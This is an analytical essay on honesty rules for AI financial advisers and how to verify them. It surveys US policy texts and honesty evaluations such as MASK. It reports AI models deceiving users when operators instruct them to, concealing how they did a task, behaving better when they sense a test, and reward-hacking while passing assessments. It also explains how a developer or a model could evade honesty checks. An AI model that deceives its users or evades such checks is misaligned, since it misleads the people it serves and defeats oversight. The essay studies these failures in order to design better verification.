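# Verifiable honesty requirements for AI advisers and their competition with human advisers

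## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

An honesty requirement is a rule that a class of advisers must meet a stated standard of honesty or truthfulness and submit to a check. Most recent proposals of this kind concern AI systems, which raises the question of how they would affect competition with human advisers. Suppose a saver can consult either an AI system or a human financial planner. An outside body has tested the AI system and certified that it does not tell clients things it takes to be false. The planner may be just as honest but can only promise to be. If the saver thinks the certificate is worth more than the promise, the AI system gains business from a rule meant to restrain it.

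The case is hypothetical, and United States law currently places the stricter duty on human advisers instead. Morga (2026), in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, reported that certified financial planners have a legal responsibility to give the most fitting advice and that AI tools have none. "There's no AI that is a fiduciary", one planner told her, meaning that no AI is legally required to put the client's interest first. The planners' duty may give a client a legal claim after harm occurs, but it does not let the saver check, on the day of the meeting, which planners are meeting it.

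### Truthful, honest and verifiably honest

The usual definitions come from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a long proposal for AI standards that later work still argues with. They define three properties of a speaker:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the speaker states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every S, if the speaker states S, then the speaker believes S.
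- Undeluded: for every S, if the speaker believes S, then S is true.

An honest speaker is therefore truthful if it is also undeluded, but not if it has false beliefs. An adviser that believes nothing and says nothing satisfies all three definitions, so a standard also has to leave the adviser a reason to be useful.

Suppose the planner tells the saver that a fund charges 0.2% a year, because the provider's fact sheet gives that figure, but the provider raised the fee yesterday. The statement is honest but false. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) gives an example of the reverse case, a true statement that misleads, taken from earlier work by Coleman and Kay. John asks Mary, whom he has just started seeing, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she also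 went on a date with him last night. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and a fund salesman does it when he quotes three good years and leaves out seven bad ones.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues count Mary as dishonest. In their view, an act is honest to the extent that it gives the other person real reasons to trust the speaker to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together. This definition is closer to ordinary usage than one based on whether words match beliefs, but it is harder to test. The verdict depends on the purpose of the conversation and the speaker's role, and they concede that the social role of AI systems is still underspecified. A rule-maker has reason to start with the narrower definition, that words match beliefs, and then ask separately how much paltering the rule should cover.

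Even the narrow sense needs some account of what an AI system believes. Evans and colleagues suggest ascribing to it the beliefs that best predict its behaviour where it acts competently, provided those beliefs also correspond to the computations that produce the behaviour. Researchers can sometimes read these beliefs from a model's internals. Where they cannot, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined". *Position* (2026) argues more optimistically that a tester can reword a question in adversarial ways and check whether the model's stated confidence still matches its internal probabilities.

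Verifiable honesty is honesty that an outsider can confirm with a check that a dishonest adviser would probably fail. If honest and dishonest advisers pass a check equally often, the saver learns nothing about an adviser's honesty from a pass, even if the adviser receives an official-looking certificate.

### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. Farrell and Rabin (1996) illustrate the idea in *Cheap Talk* with a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If she wants only the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. In the intermediate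 case, she wants to seem somewhat more able than she is, but not much more, and her words can give Rayco rough but not exact information.

In this theory, a human planner's word still has some value, which depends on how far the planner's interests overlap with the saver's. Savers trust an honest planner on commission less because a dishonest one in the same position would say the same things. In practice this loss of trust may be smaller, since, as Farrell and Rabin remark, people seem to lie less and question each other less than game theory implies they should.

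In the opposite setting, verifiable disclosure, the adviser may stay silent but cannot state a falsehood. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a company that shows investors an audited financial statement when it offers its shares. The buyer must then decide what to infer from missing information. If the buyer assumes the worst about anything left out, sellers have a reason to disclose it (economists call the resulting chain of disclosures unravelling).

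Most real advice mixes the two. *Verification Required* (2026) models this as a game in which the listener has tools that can check some of the speaker's claims, and the speaker is penalized when a reliable tool contradicts an explicit claim. The penalty makes a blatant lie less attractive than leaving something out. A certificate of honesty would go further than such tools because it would cover the speaker rather than individual claims, so it would extend to matters the saver could never look up, such as whether the adviser really thinks it better to wait a year.

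Today's AI advisers have no such certificate, so their advice is still cheap talk. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) write in *Truthful AI Advisors* that they "cannot commit to an externally verified signaling policy". Their experiment gave eight language models a number between 0 and 1 and a higher payoff if the listener's guess was too high by a set amount, the model's bias. A strategic speaker would reveal only which of a few broad ranges contained the number. The models instead tended to state the number plus their bias, which is false, but a listener who knows the bias can subtract it. Their messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative outcome in the theory, and telling them to maximise their own payoff changed almost nothing.

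That is reassuring about how the models usually behave, but much less reassuring about relying on them. When told how many ranges the theory prescribes, the models with stronger reasoning stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages. They were therefore able to be strategically vague, and a saver cannot see what instructions an adviser has been given.

### Why AI systems might face a stricter standard

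Evans and colleagues first observe that humans lie much less than they could. Laws against fraud and perjury restrain them, as does the contempt of other people. Hiring someone to lie is also risky, because that person may become a whistleblower. These restraints weaken when the speaker is a machine. Many of the laws require an intention to deceive, an AI system need not care about its reputation, and whoever deployed it can claim the deception was an accident. New restraints are therefore needed, and for several reasons they can be stricter than the rules for people.

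Honesty may be easier to check in an AI system than in a person. A certifier can test the system before release, and an operator can record everything it says, with context, for later review that is partly automated. Recording a person in the same way would require constant surveillance, and on testing in advance, they write, "We have no corresponding way of verifying that a human is robustly truthful." The right to lie also matters less for a machine. People who lost it would lose some free speech and some means of protecting their privacy, whereas AI systems have no comparable claim, at least until someone shows that they have moral standing. The public may also accept harsher punishment for an AI lie than for a human one.

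The points about rights and penalties explain why a strict rule would be tolerable, but only the point about checking concerns whether it would work, and in 2021 the checks were only sketches. The wider idea has since entered practice in a weaker form. In its constitution for its Claude models, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Anthropic asks for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in many accounts of human ethics, ruling out, for example, a white lie about a gift one dislikes. This is a developer's aim for its own product, and without an outside check it falls short of an honesty requirement.

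If a check did work, the AI system would have a verification of its honesty that its human rivals could not obtain, and clients might come to trust the adviser under the stricter rule more. Evans and colleagues mention related points but don't develop this idea. They expect some people to resent unwelcome claims from AI systems for being "especially convincing", and they expect the use of an uncertified system to become a warning sign. They also foresee companies worrying that compliance will put them at a disadvantage, and answer that the worry eases if everyone in an industry meets the same standard. That answer does not apply to the saver's two advisers, because they compete for the same client and only one of them is under the rule, so any advantage or disadvantage it creates remains.

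### Three kinds of advantage, three roles

"Advantage" can mean that the audience believes an adviser more, so that the same statement changes opinion more. It can also mean that the adviser wins more clients, or has more influence over public decisions such as elections and laws. A rule might produce one of these advantages without the others.

Survey evidence already shows a gap between how much people believe in advisers and how much they use them. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* describes a spring 2026 Gallup study in which 79% of American adults had at least some confidence in the expertise of financial advisers, yet only 32% of those who had sought guidance in the past year had used one. Eighteen percent of guidance-seekers had used AI tools, although no more than three in ten adults had even some confidence in them, and 3% had a great deal. The gap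 is rough, because the question was about expertise, not honesty, and the confidence figures cover all adults while the usage figures cover only those who sought guidance. Price probably explains part of it, since Morga notes that cost often deters younger adults from hiring a planner. A certificate could therefore raise belief in AI advisers but barely change their market share. AI advisers could just as well take clients from planners on price alone, without a certificate.

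An adviser's influence over public decisions depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much they believe it. A person can write one article for millions of readers or talk with people one conversation at a time. A conversational AI system can talk with millions of people individually, so a slight gain in credibility in each conversation could add up to a large effect on an election, even if nobody switched advisers.

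The answer may also depend on the job. An adviser speaks to a client who decides about their own affairs and may find out later how the advice turned out. A political speaker addresses many people who decide together, often about disputed facts, and who expect some deception. A market intermediary carries information between two sides of a deal. Evans and colleagues give the example of a used car that is in good condition, but the buyer can't tell, so the two sides never agree on a price. A truthful AI intermediary could report the car's condition, and the sale would go through. Some of the AI's gain would then come from trades that would not otherwise have happened, and human brokers would lose nothing from those trades.

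### How the rule could cost AI advisers instead

A party forbidden to lie could equally lose to rivals who are allowed to. The human planner can tell the saver that a portfolio is sure to beat the market. If the certified AI system believes otherwise, it has to say that a cheap index fund will probably do better, or say nothing. If the saver doesn't notice the certificate, or prefers the planner's answer, the AI system loses a client because of the rule.

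In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) offer some evidence that competition rewards this. They trained two small language models on the reactions of simulated customers, voters and social media users, keeping the messages the audience preferred. After training, one of them, Llama, won about 56% of sales comparisons against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. In the election task it gained almost 5 points, while disinformation rose from 5.08% to 6.41% of messages. Misconduct also increased in most of their other comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But if the automated detector was roughly right, one extra misleading pitch in about 300 cannot alone explain six extra wins in every hundred. Most of the gain must then have come from something else in the messages, which an honest competitor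 might be able to copy.

A more direct test supports the same conclusion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers told one model to use fabricated information. Its inaccuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Because inaccuracy rose so little, this is weak evidence that lying never makes a model more persuasive, but it does count against assuming that lying always does.

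How well a certified adviser competes depends largely on whether audiences can tell it from one that merely seems trustworthy. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) warns that AI firms may gain more users through flattery and cues of trustworthiness than through information users can verify. If those cues win as much trust as a certificate, an honest adviser is restricted by the requirement without being trusted more for meeting it.

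Someone designing an honesty rule for AI advisers must first decide what it forbids, because a ban on falsehoods and a ban on misleading people need different tests. They must then decide how to check compliance, and find out whether any available check would catch a dishonest adviser. They can only then work out who gains in theory, and test how far an adviser can still steer an audience without lying. Next, evidence from markets for advice and from politics can show whether real clients and voters respond as the theory assumes. The last decision is whether to leave human advisers alone, offer them some check of their own, or make them answer for results.

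## Deciding what the rule forbids

Suppose a fund company runs the saver's AI adviser and has instructed it to sell Fund A, which charges 1.5% a year. A competing index fund, Fund B, charges 0.2%. If both earned 6% a year before fees, $10,000 would grow in 30 years to about $37,000 in Fund A and about $54,000 in Fund B. The adviser has several ways to sell Fund A anyway:

- It can state that Fund A charges 0.2% a year, although the prospectus gives 1.5%.
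- It can state that it expects Fund A's manager to earn back the higher fee. Informed analysts disagree about this, but the adviser's own estimate is that the manager will fail.
- It can state that Fund A costs nothing to buy. This is true, because the fund has no entry charge, but the saver may conclude that the fund is cheap.
- It can describe Fund A accurately, including the fee, and never mention Fund B.

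All of these lead the saver to the same fund, but a rule-maker needs a different standard to stop each one.

### Four standards, from weakest to strongest

The least demanding standard, which Evans and colleagues propose, forbids negligent falsehoods. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The false fee is a clear case. A judge has to establish that the prospectus contradicts the statement and that a competent system would have known. The judge considers what information the adviser had, how well current AI understands the subject, and what standard of evidence is normal in the field. If the provider raised the fee yesterday and had not yet published the change, the adviser has not violated this standard.

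The judge does not have to ask why the adviser made the statement or whether the saver lost money by it. Evans and colleagues leave harm out because tracing it takes a lot of work and because some victims never learn they were deceived. They would let the acceptable likelihood of error vary with the context and lower it as AI improves. Even a claim that is probably true could break the rule if the adviser stated it with far more confidence than it deserved. The adviser can still make the forecast about the manager, since no judge can show that it is likely to be false. It can also mislead with true statements or stay silent.

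A second standard forbids any statement that the system disbelieves. This rules out the insincere forecast, but the judge must then establish what the system believes. Evans and colleagues doubt that this can be done for every system. A developer who wanted an adviser that could lie might build one whose internal workings are especially hard to interpret. An adviser may also consist of many connected models, and the one that talks to the saver may believe something that other parts of the system represent as false. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be untrue.

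The fund company can also get around this standard by training the adviser on material praising Fund A until the adviser believes the praise and is honest when it repeats it. An adviser trained to believe that the fee is 0.2% would pass the second standard and fail the first. The second standard is harder to apply than the first but does not include it, so a rule-maker who wants both protections has to adopt both. Evans and colleagues concluded that enforcing honesty alone would be insufficient. They preferred to start with truthfulness, which a judge can assess without a theory of machine belief.

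The rule must forbid misleading impressions, even when the words are true, to stop the adviser from saying that Fund A "costs nothing to buy". The judge must then work out what the listener would conclude. A professional investor knows that a fund without an entry charge may still have a high annual fee, but a first-time saver may not. United States consumer law accounts for such differences by considering a typical listener. According to *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect what that consumer decides. Under this standard, the adviser can still choose which subjects to raise, flatter the saver, or press for a quick decision, as long as none of this creates a false belief.

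Evans and colleagues call a system broadly truthful if it also avoids misleading people with true statements, is clear and informative, and is open about the limits of its knowledge. They would like AI systems to meet this standard eventually, but they don't propose it as a rule, because developers would not know exactly what it required and judges could not apply it consistently.

The most demanding standard is a duty to volunteer what matters, similar to the one certified planners already have. The adviser would have to mention Fund B without being asked. A judge would need to know what the saver wanted, what the adviser knew, and whether the missing information would probably have changed the decision. The adviser could still list Fund B as the thirty-first of forty alternatives, so the judge would also have to rule on order and emphasis. A general duty of this kind would be unworkable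 for an intermediary, because an AI system negotiating the sale of a house cannot volunteer to the buyer the lowest price the seller would accept. Evans and colleagues, by contrast, would almost always let an AI system stay silent.

### How a ban on lies can backfire

A judge can only compare an adviser's statements with the available evidence, using some procedure, and certify that the adviser rarely says things which that procedure marks as false. Such an adviser is more accurately called "credible" than "truthful". The difference matters because developers will train their systems to pass. If judges check fees against prospectuses but seldom examine claims about risk, developers have a reason to make their advisers accurate about fees and merely plausible about risk. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

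An adviser that profits from misleading people also has a reason to switch to whatever methods the rule still allows. Suppose the false fee would mislead 30 in every 100 savers, and the line about costing nothing to buy would mislead 20. After a ban on falsehoods, the adviser uses the second. The harm has moved to a permitted form (displaced harm), though in this case it has also fallen by a third.

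The certificate may then undo the improvement. Savers who were wary of the adviser become less so when they learn that an official body has approved it. If the permitted line now misleads 35 in every hundred, they are worse off than they were without the rule. This second effect, indirect harm, is most serious in combination with the first, because savers come to trust the adviser more just as it starts using methods the certificate does not cover. The figures are invented, but they show that displacement alone only makes a rule less effective. For the objection to hold and the rule to do net damage, savers must also extend their new trust in the adviser's explicit claims to everything else it does.

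Crude lies are also useful as a warning. A saver who catches an adviser misstating a fee becomes more careful with its other advice. If the rule removes the lies people can spot but leaves the manipulation they can't, they lose this warning. Too little trust is less of a problem, because firms with a useful product have a strong incentive to overcome unjustified distrust. Unjustified trust can last longer, because an adviser that benefits from it has no reason to correct it.

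It is difficult to forbid misleading impressions as well, because almost any short description misleads in some respect. If the adviser tells the saver that Fund A fell less than the market in the last crash, the saver will have a better idea of its risk but may form a worse idea of its likely return. A rule against making any belief less accurate would therefore forbid nearly everything. The rule could instead weigh the improvements against the errors, but that would allow a great deal of deliberate steering, and somebody would have to decide which of the saver's beliefs mattered most.

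Silence can also mislead. If the adviser normally comments on fees but omits them for Fund A, the saver may infer that the fee is unremarkable. If a highly capable adviser says it has no opinion of Fund B, the saver may suspect that something is wrong with the fund. Several advisers can also divide a misleading argument between them. One tells the saver that funds without entry charges are often good value, and another mentions that Fund A has no entry charge. The saver wrongly concludes that Fund A is good value, but a judge who looks at each statement separately may find nothing to penalise.

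Evans and colleagues offer a partial answer, which they call truthfulness amplification. A user can question a truthful system about its own earlier statements, for example by asking, "Would a trusted third-party judge your statement to be misleading?" If the adviser must answer truthfully, a narrow ban on falsehoods becomes much more powerful. An adviser that left out a cheaper fund would have to admit it when the saver asked, or refuse to answer, and a refusal would also warn the saver.

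This works only if the saver asks, and most people will not question every recommendation. The saver also has to know what to ask about. A general question such as "did you mislead me?" avoids that problem, but the adviser needs to know a good deal about what the saver believes and cares about to answer it reliably, or to avoid misleading the saver in the first place. An adviser with that knowledge can also predict which savers are likely to ask, or to check its answers. It can then mislead the others, and if one of them does ask, it can give a false denial that will probably go unnoticed.

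Rare detection might still deter lying if the penalty were large. If the company earns $200 from each saver its adviser deceives and judges discover one deception in a hundred, lying stops being profitable once the fine exceeds $20,000. But if judges ignore motive and harm, the same fine applies to an honest adviser that misreads a prospectus. A fine large enough to deter the most profitable lies could therefore make honest advisers too expensive to run. This is a reason to consider harm or profit when setting the penalty, even if the definition of a violation leaves them out.

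Follow-up questions are more promising before release, when a professional tester can ask them every time. The tester would still have to anticipate what matters to very different users. A certifier can reduce the remaining risk by describing the certificate narrowly ("states fees accurately" instead of "truthful") and showing users examples of the worst manipulation that could still pass certification. Sellers of certified advisers have little incentive to do this, so the rule would probably have to require it.

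The objection is strongest for an adviser that gains by misleading people. An adviser without that incentive will still make mistakes, and users may still trust it too much, but it has no reason to look for permitted ways to deceive them. A rule-maker might therefore regulate the adviser's objectives as well as its statements. The United States government has moved partly in this direction.

### Two United States texts

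The first text governs what federal agencies may buy. In December 2025 the director of the Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), to carry out the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the memo's truth-seeking principle, language models "shall be truthful" when users ask for factual information or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A second principle, ideological neutrality, prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

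Agencies must write these principles into new contracts for language models. They must also ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also request the instructions that govern the model's answers, or scores from the vendor's own tests of honesty and accuracy. Vought advises them not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numerical parameters that determine what a model does. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The memo does not cover national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there. It expires in December 2027 unless the director extends it.

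The memo's wording is strict, with no exception for honest mistakes, but the documents it requires do not prove that a model is honest. The memo sets no pass mark, requires no outside test, and makes the honesty scores optional. A vendor could supply every required document for a model that lies, provided that users did not notice the lies and report them.

The second text, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would apply to AI products sold to the public. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, released it in July 2026. The statement proposes how to apply that ban to companies that market AI. Public comments closed on 31 July. At the end of August the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective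 date, and no final version has been found since.

According to Stanford Law School's summary, the commission argues that companies market AI as a way of applying human knowledge to the customer's own goals, so customers reasonably expect truthful and accurate answers. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal is therefore misleading them about the product. By this reasoning, the fund company would seem to be deceiving the saver if it hides the instruction to favour Fund A, whatever its adviser says about fees.

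The company could comply by disclosing the instruction. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that a line in the terms of service would not be enough, and that the disclosure must be more prominent the more the practice differs from what users expect. Wrong answers caused by real technical limits would not count as deception on their own, but a company could still break the law by understating how often they occur.

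This exemption separates the proposal from the negligent-falsehood standard. Evans and colleagues want the judge to ignore why a system said something false, whereas the commission would have to find out. If the adviser misstates a fee because it is badly built, the commission would generally take no action against the company, even if a better system would have avoided the mistake. But the company may be liable if the adviser misstates the fee because the company steered it toward selling Fund A. The proposal is closest to a ban on misleading impressions, combined with a duty to volunteer the goal the system is pursuing.

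The proposal does not require proof of honesty either. A company could sell its adviser without first passing a test, and the burden of proof would fall on the commission afterwards. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, notes in its comment that the commission must show a material misrepresentation or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers, but need not show that anyone was actually deceived. The company would hold most of the evidence about steering. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises companies to consider whether their records identify the competing objectives for which they optimise a model, which would help an investigator, though savers would never see those records.

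### Who decides what is accurate

The commission can settle the fund case without deciding any disputed question, because it only has to find the hidden instruction and check whether the company disclosed it. The proposal became controversial because the commission applied the same reasoning to bias. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports the commission's view that companies may break the law by training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against specific groups. The commission treats such training as a possible departure from accuracy. The State Attorneys General (2026) reply in their comment that AI models are biased to begin with, and that removing unlawful bias is "a Feature, not a Bug".

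Both sides say they want accurate systems, but they disagree about what an accurate answer would have been before anyone adjusted the model. Developers steer every model in some sense when they choose the training data and decide which answers to reward, so there may be no neutral version for comparison. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) similarly argues that the commission misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Disclosure would avoid some of these disputes, but the commission would still have to decide which adjustments a reasonable user would not expect.

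The dispute also affects who may regulate. The FTC (2026) announced that Colorado's AI law appears to force companies to alter their models' output to advance the state's "ideological objectives", and that federal law overrides such a state law wherever the two conflict. In the full proposal, which Compliance Alliance (2026) reproduces as *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the commission argues that steering can be deceptive even when a company does it to obey a state law, though truthful disclosure may prevent the deception. Sayyed (2026), in a comment for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that this concession undermines the claim of conflict, because if disclosure is enough, a company can obey Colorado, tell its users so, and satisfy both governments.

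Sayyed also disputes the promise on which the commission's case rests. The commission claims that companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer that current technology and the company's resources allow. Sayyed thinks this theory of implied promises goes beyond the commission's own established policy on deception. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the commission quotes companies' marketing in support. Such quotations are good evidence against a company that advertised accuracy, but much weaker against one that did not.

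Free-speech groups object to the commission judging what is true. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". They want the commission to withdraw the proposal and return to protecting consumers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the commission that state AI laws raise free-speech problems, but for similar reasons urges it to use its own powers with restraint. The commission has also faced political backlash before. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that in 1978 the commission proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary food during children's programmes, and that Congress responded by curbing its powers.

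In 2021, Evans and colleagues acknowledged that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. They also feared that people might stop questioning official judgments. To reduce both risks, they recommended penalising only egregious untruths, allowing AI systems to propose unconventional views, and not binding judges too closely to earlier decisions. The rules as worded would not restrict human speech, as they noted, but a company may regard its model's answers as its own speech, and the rules would affect people who write or research with AI.

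The FTC made its proposal after President Trump directed it by executive order to address state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". Its chairman said that public comments would help it form a policy that advanced the president's goal of American dominance in AI. An elected leader thus set the agenda of a body that would rule on accuracy, although this does not show that the commission would judge individual cases unfairly. A president with different views could direct the same body to treat a different set of answers as distorted.

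Capture is a risk from the start, because control over what AI systems may say is valuable and powerful groups will compete for it. Judges can also drift from the truth without a political plot. If nearly everyone believes something false and finds the truth offensive, a certifier has little to gain by approving the one adviser that states it. And because users expect consistency, an adviser that protects one popular falsehood may also have to give wrong answers to related questions.

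A rule-maker can limit the damage by applying the first standard only to matters a judge can settle from records, such as fees, prices and contract terms. The second standard has an advantage on disputed questions, because the judge compares the adviser's statement with the adviser's beliefs and doesn't have to declare which side is right. Governments could still pressure developers to train models that sincerely believe the approved answer, and those models would meet the second standard.

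## Checking whether an adviser's honesty can be verified

To enforce a ban on statements the adviser disbelieves, a judge has to find out what the adviser believes. Suppose a certifier offers to do this for the fund company's AI system, and to issue a certificate of honesty if the system passes. The certificate is worth something to the saver only if the certifier can establish four things:

- Belief: what the system believes, for example that Fund A's manager will not earn back the higher fee.
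- Match: that its statements agree with its beliefs, even when it has a reason to say something else.
- Reach: that they also agree outside the test, with real savers and with questions no tester tried.
- Identity: that the system talking to the saver is the one the certifier tested, under the same instructions.

A dishonest company needs to break only one of these links, and no current method covers all four.

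### Asking once neutrally and once under pressure

The best-developed test asks a system about the same fact twice, once with a reason to lie and once without. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built it from 1,500 examples. Each starts with a factual claim that has a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has three steps:

1. The testers ask the model about the claim three times in a neutral way, and for yes-or-no claims they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
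2. In a separate conversation, they give the model a reason to say something else, for instance by asking for text that would serve somebody's interests better if it were false.
3. A second language model works out what each answer claims, and a program compares the two claims. If they differ, the answer under pressure counts as a lie.

The honesty score does not depend on whether the belief is true, so an adviser that is sincerely wrong about a fee is not penalised. Among ten well-known models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more often. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of results for seven newer models, reports that most of them follow the same pattern. The two exceptions were much more honest than the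 pattern predicts and also among the most accurate.

The best scores have risen greatly. Scale Labs' *MASK* publicly ranks AI systems using 500 private examples. The company built the test with the Center for AI Safety. The top system avoids lying in 96.3% of cases. More than a quarter of the examples resemble the saver's situation, because the operator's instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something different.

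Progress has not been steady, however. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September 2026 models, gives Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 85%, against 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, explains that Mythos 5.1 was more willing to contradict its stated beliefs when the operator's instructions steered it that way. For example, it wrote that the moon landing was faked, after noting in its reasoning that this was false but that the request seemed "low-harm". This kind of failure matters most to the saver because the fund company writes its adviser's instructions. Nobody has shown whether the model would also treat an insincere forecast about a fund as low-harm.

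A model can score high without always stating its belief openly, because evasive answers and answers on subjects where it has no stable belief do not count as lies. According to Scale Labs, these cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of the total, depending on the model. If the figure were 30% for a model that scored 96%, that model would have openly stated its belief only 66% of the time.

The automated scoring also makes mistakes. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels agreed with the automated ones in 86.4% of cases. The 13.6% disagreement rate is more than three times the lie rate of the top-ranked system. They measured agreement on older models, so the scoring may be more accurate for models that answer more clearly. Until someone checks, a certifier could not confidently distinguish a model that scores 96% from one that scores 93%.

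The test also covers only explicit falsehoods about verifiable facts, so it leaves out much of what an adviser does, such as making forecasts about fund managers or failing to mention Fund B. In a separate test in the Anthropic report, testers gave models programming tasks whose solutions were already in the files. Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A model can therefore avoid contradicting itself in most of the MASK examples and still conceal how it did its work.

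### How the wording of a test changes the result

A test score depends on the test as well as the system. Bronder (2026) demonstrated this in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* by changing the test while keeping the model the same. The model played a text adventure with a limited number of moves and eventually had to declare how its quest had turned out. If it completed the quest, the software immediately ended the game and recorded a win, so any declaration that the quest was complete was false. Bronder therefore needed no human or AI judge to identify these false claims.

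At first the model could declare the quest either complete or unreachable, and it made one of these strong claims in 38 of 40 games. Bronder then added a third option, "incomplete", and ran the same games again. Strong claims fell to 7 of 40, and the model chose the new option 28 times. In another comparison, Bronder added one sentence telling the model what counted as success. False verdicts fell from 18 of 59 games to none of 58, although the model gave a verdict in fewer games.

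The model was the same throughout, but someone who saw only the first version would have called the model a habitual bluffer. On three of the four games that Bronder ran ten times each, the model's verdicts also varied from run to run, so a single run would not have shown its tendencies reliably. The software also made errors. When the model wrote "But I do not halt yet", the software recorded with 75% confidence that the model had declared the quest complete.

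These results come from one model in one invented world, and they concern false claims of success, which the model may have believed. The effects may therefore be much larger or smaller in a test of financial advisers. But similar problems affect MASK. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* credits a user of the software with discovering that a widely used version judged beliefs more strictly than the original. That kind of error would tend to raise honesty scores, because a model with no recorded belief cannot be scored as lying.

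Two tests can also disagree because they measure different kinds of dishonesty. MASK showed Mythos 5.1 becoming less honest, but Anthropic's automated audit, in which other AI models put it through thousands of simulated situations, found it somewhat more honest than earlier models. The audit's honesty measures mostly covered deception that nobody had asked for, whereas the fall on MASK came from following instructions to say false things. A company free to choose which test to report could therefore truthfully advertise an improvement.

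A certifier should publish the question format, the permitted answers and the number of runs along with the score. Because developers can train on the wording, the certifier should change it regularly and retest older systems so that scores remain comparable. Private examples also help.

### Whether the honesty lasts after the test

An adviser may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic describes a simulated conversation in which Mythos 5.1 supported an emotionally dependent user over many months. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words produced descriptions such as "a reward-model scoring example". The model may have behaved just as well with a real person, but the conversation is weaker evidence of that if the model was treating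 it as a test.

The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* recalls that Anthropic trained a version of its Opus model that exploited flaws in its tasks to gain reward, and that this version still passed the company's automated assessment, with a slightly better overall score. Cheating on tasks is different from lying to clients, but the assessment failed to detect a problem that the testers already knew about.

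Passing every test question would not prove that an adviser is honest. If an adviser answers 500 questions without a lie, its true lie rate could still be as high as 3 in 500, or 0.6%, by a standard statistical rule, even if the questions were a fair sample of its work. That could mean 6,000 lies over a million conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

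An AI system could evade an honesty test by lying too rarely for the test to detect. Anthropic checked whether its models could act at such a low rate by asking them to take a harmless, specified action 1% of the time, with 4,000 attempts in each condition. When the prompt supplied a source of randomness, or a procedure for creating one, the models took the action at least occasionally. Without that help, they never did. This is modestly reassuring for now, but only for models that have to invent the method themselves, because a dishonest company could program the randomness from outside.

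### Looking inside, asking for a confession, and identifying the model

Because questioning can fail in these ways, researchers also look for signs of lying in a model's internal activity. The simplest detectors are trained on examples of honest and deceptive answers. In early 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built one for the model Llama 3.3 70B. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in Apollo's scenarios. Apollo still considered its performance insufficient for a robust defence. Such a detector is trained on lies that somebody has already identified, so it may miss a different kind of lie from the fund company's adviser.

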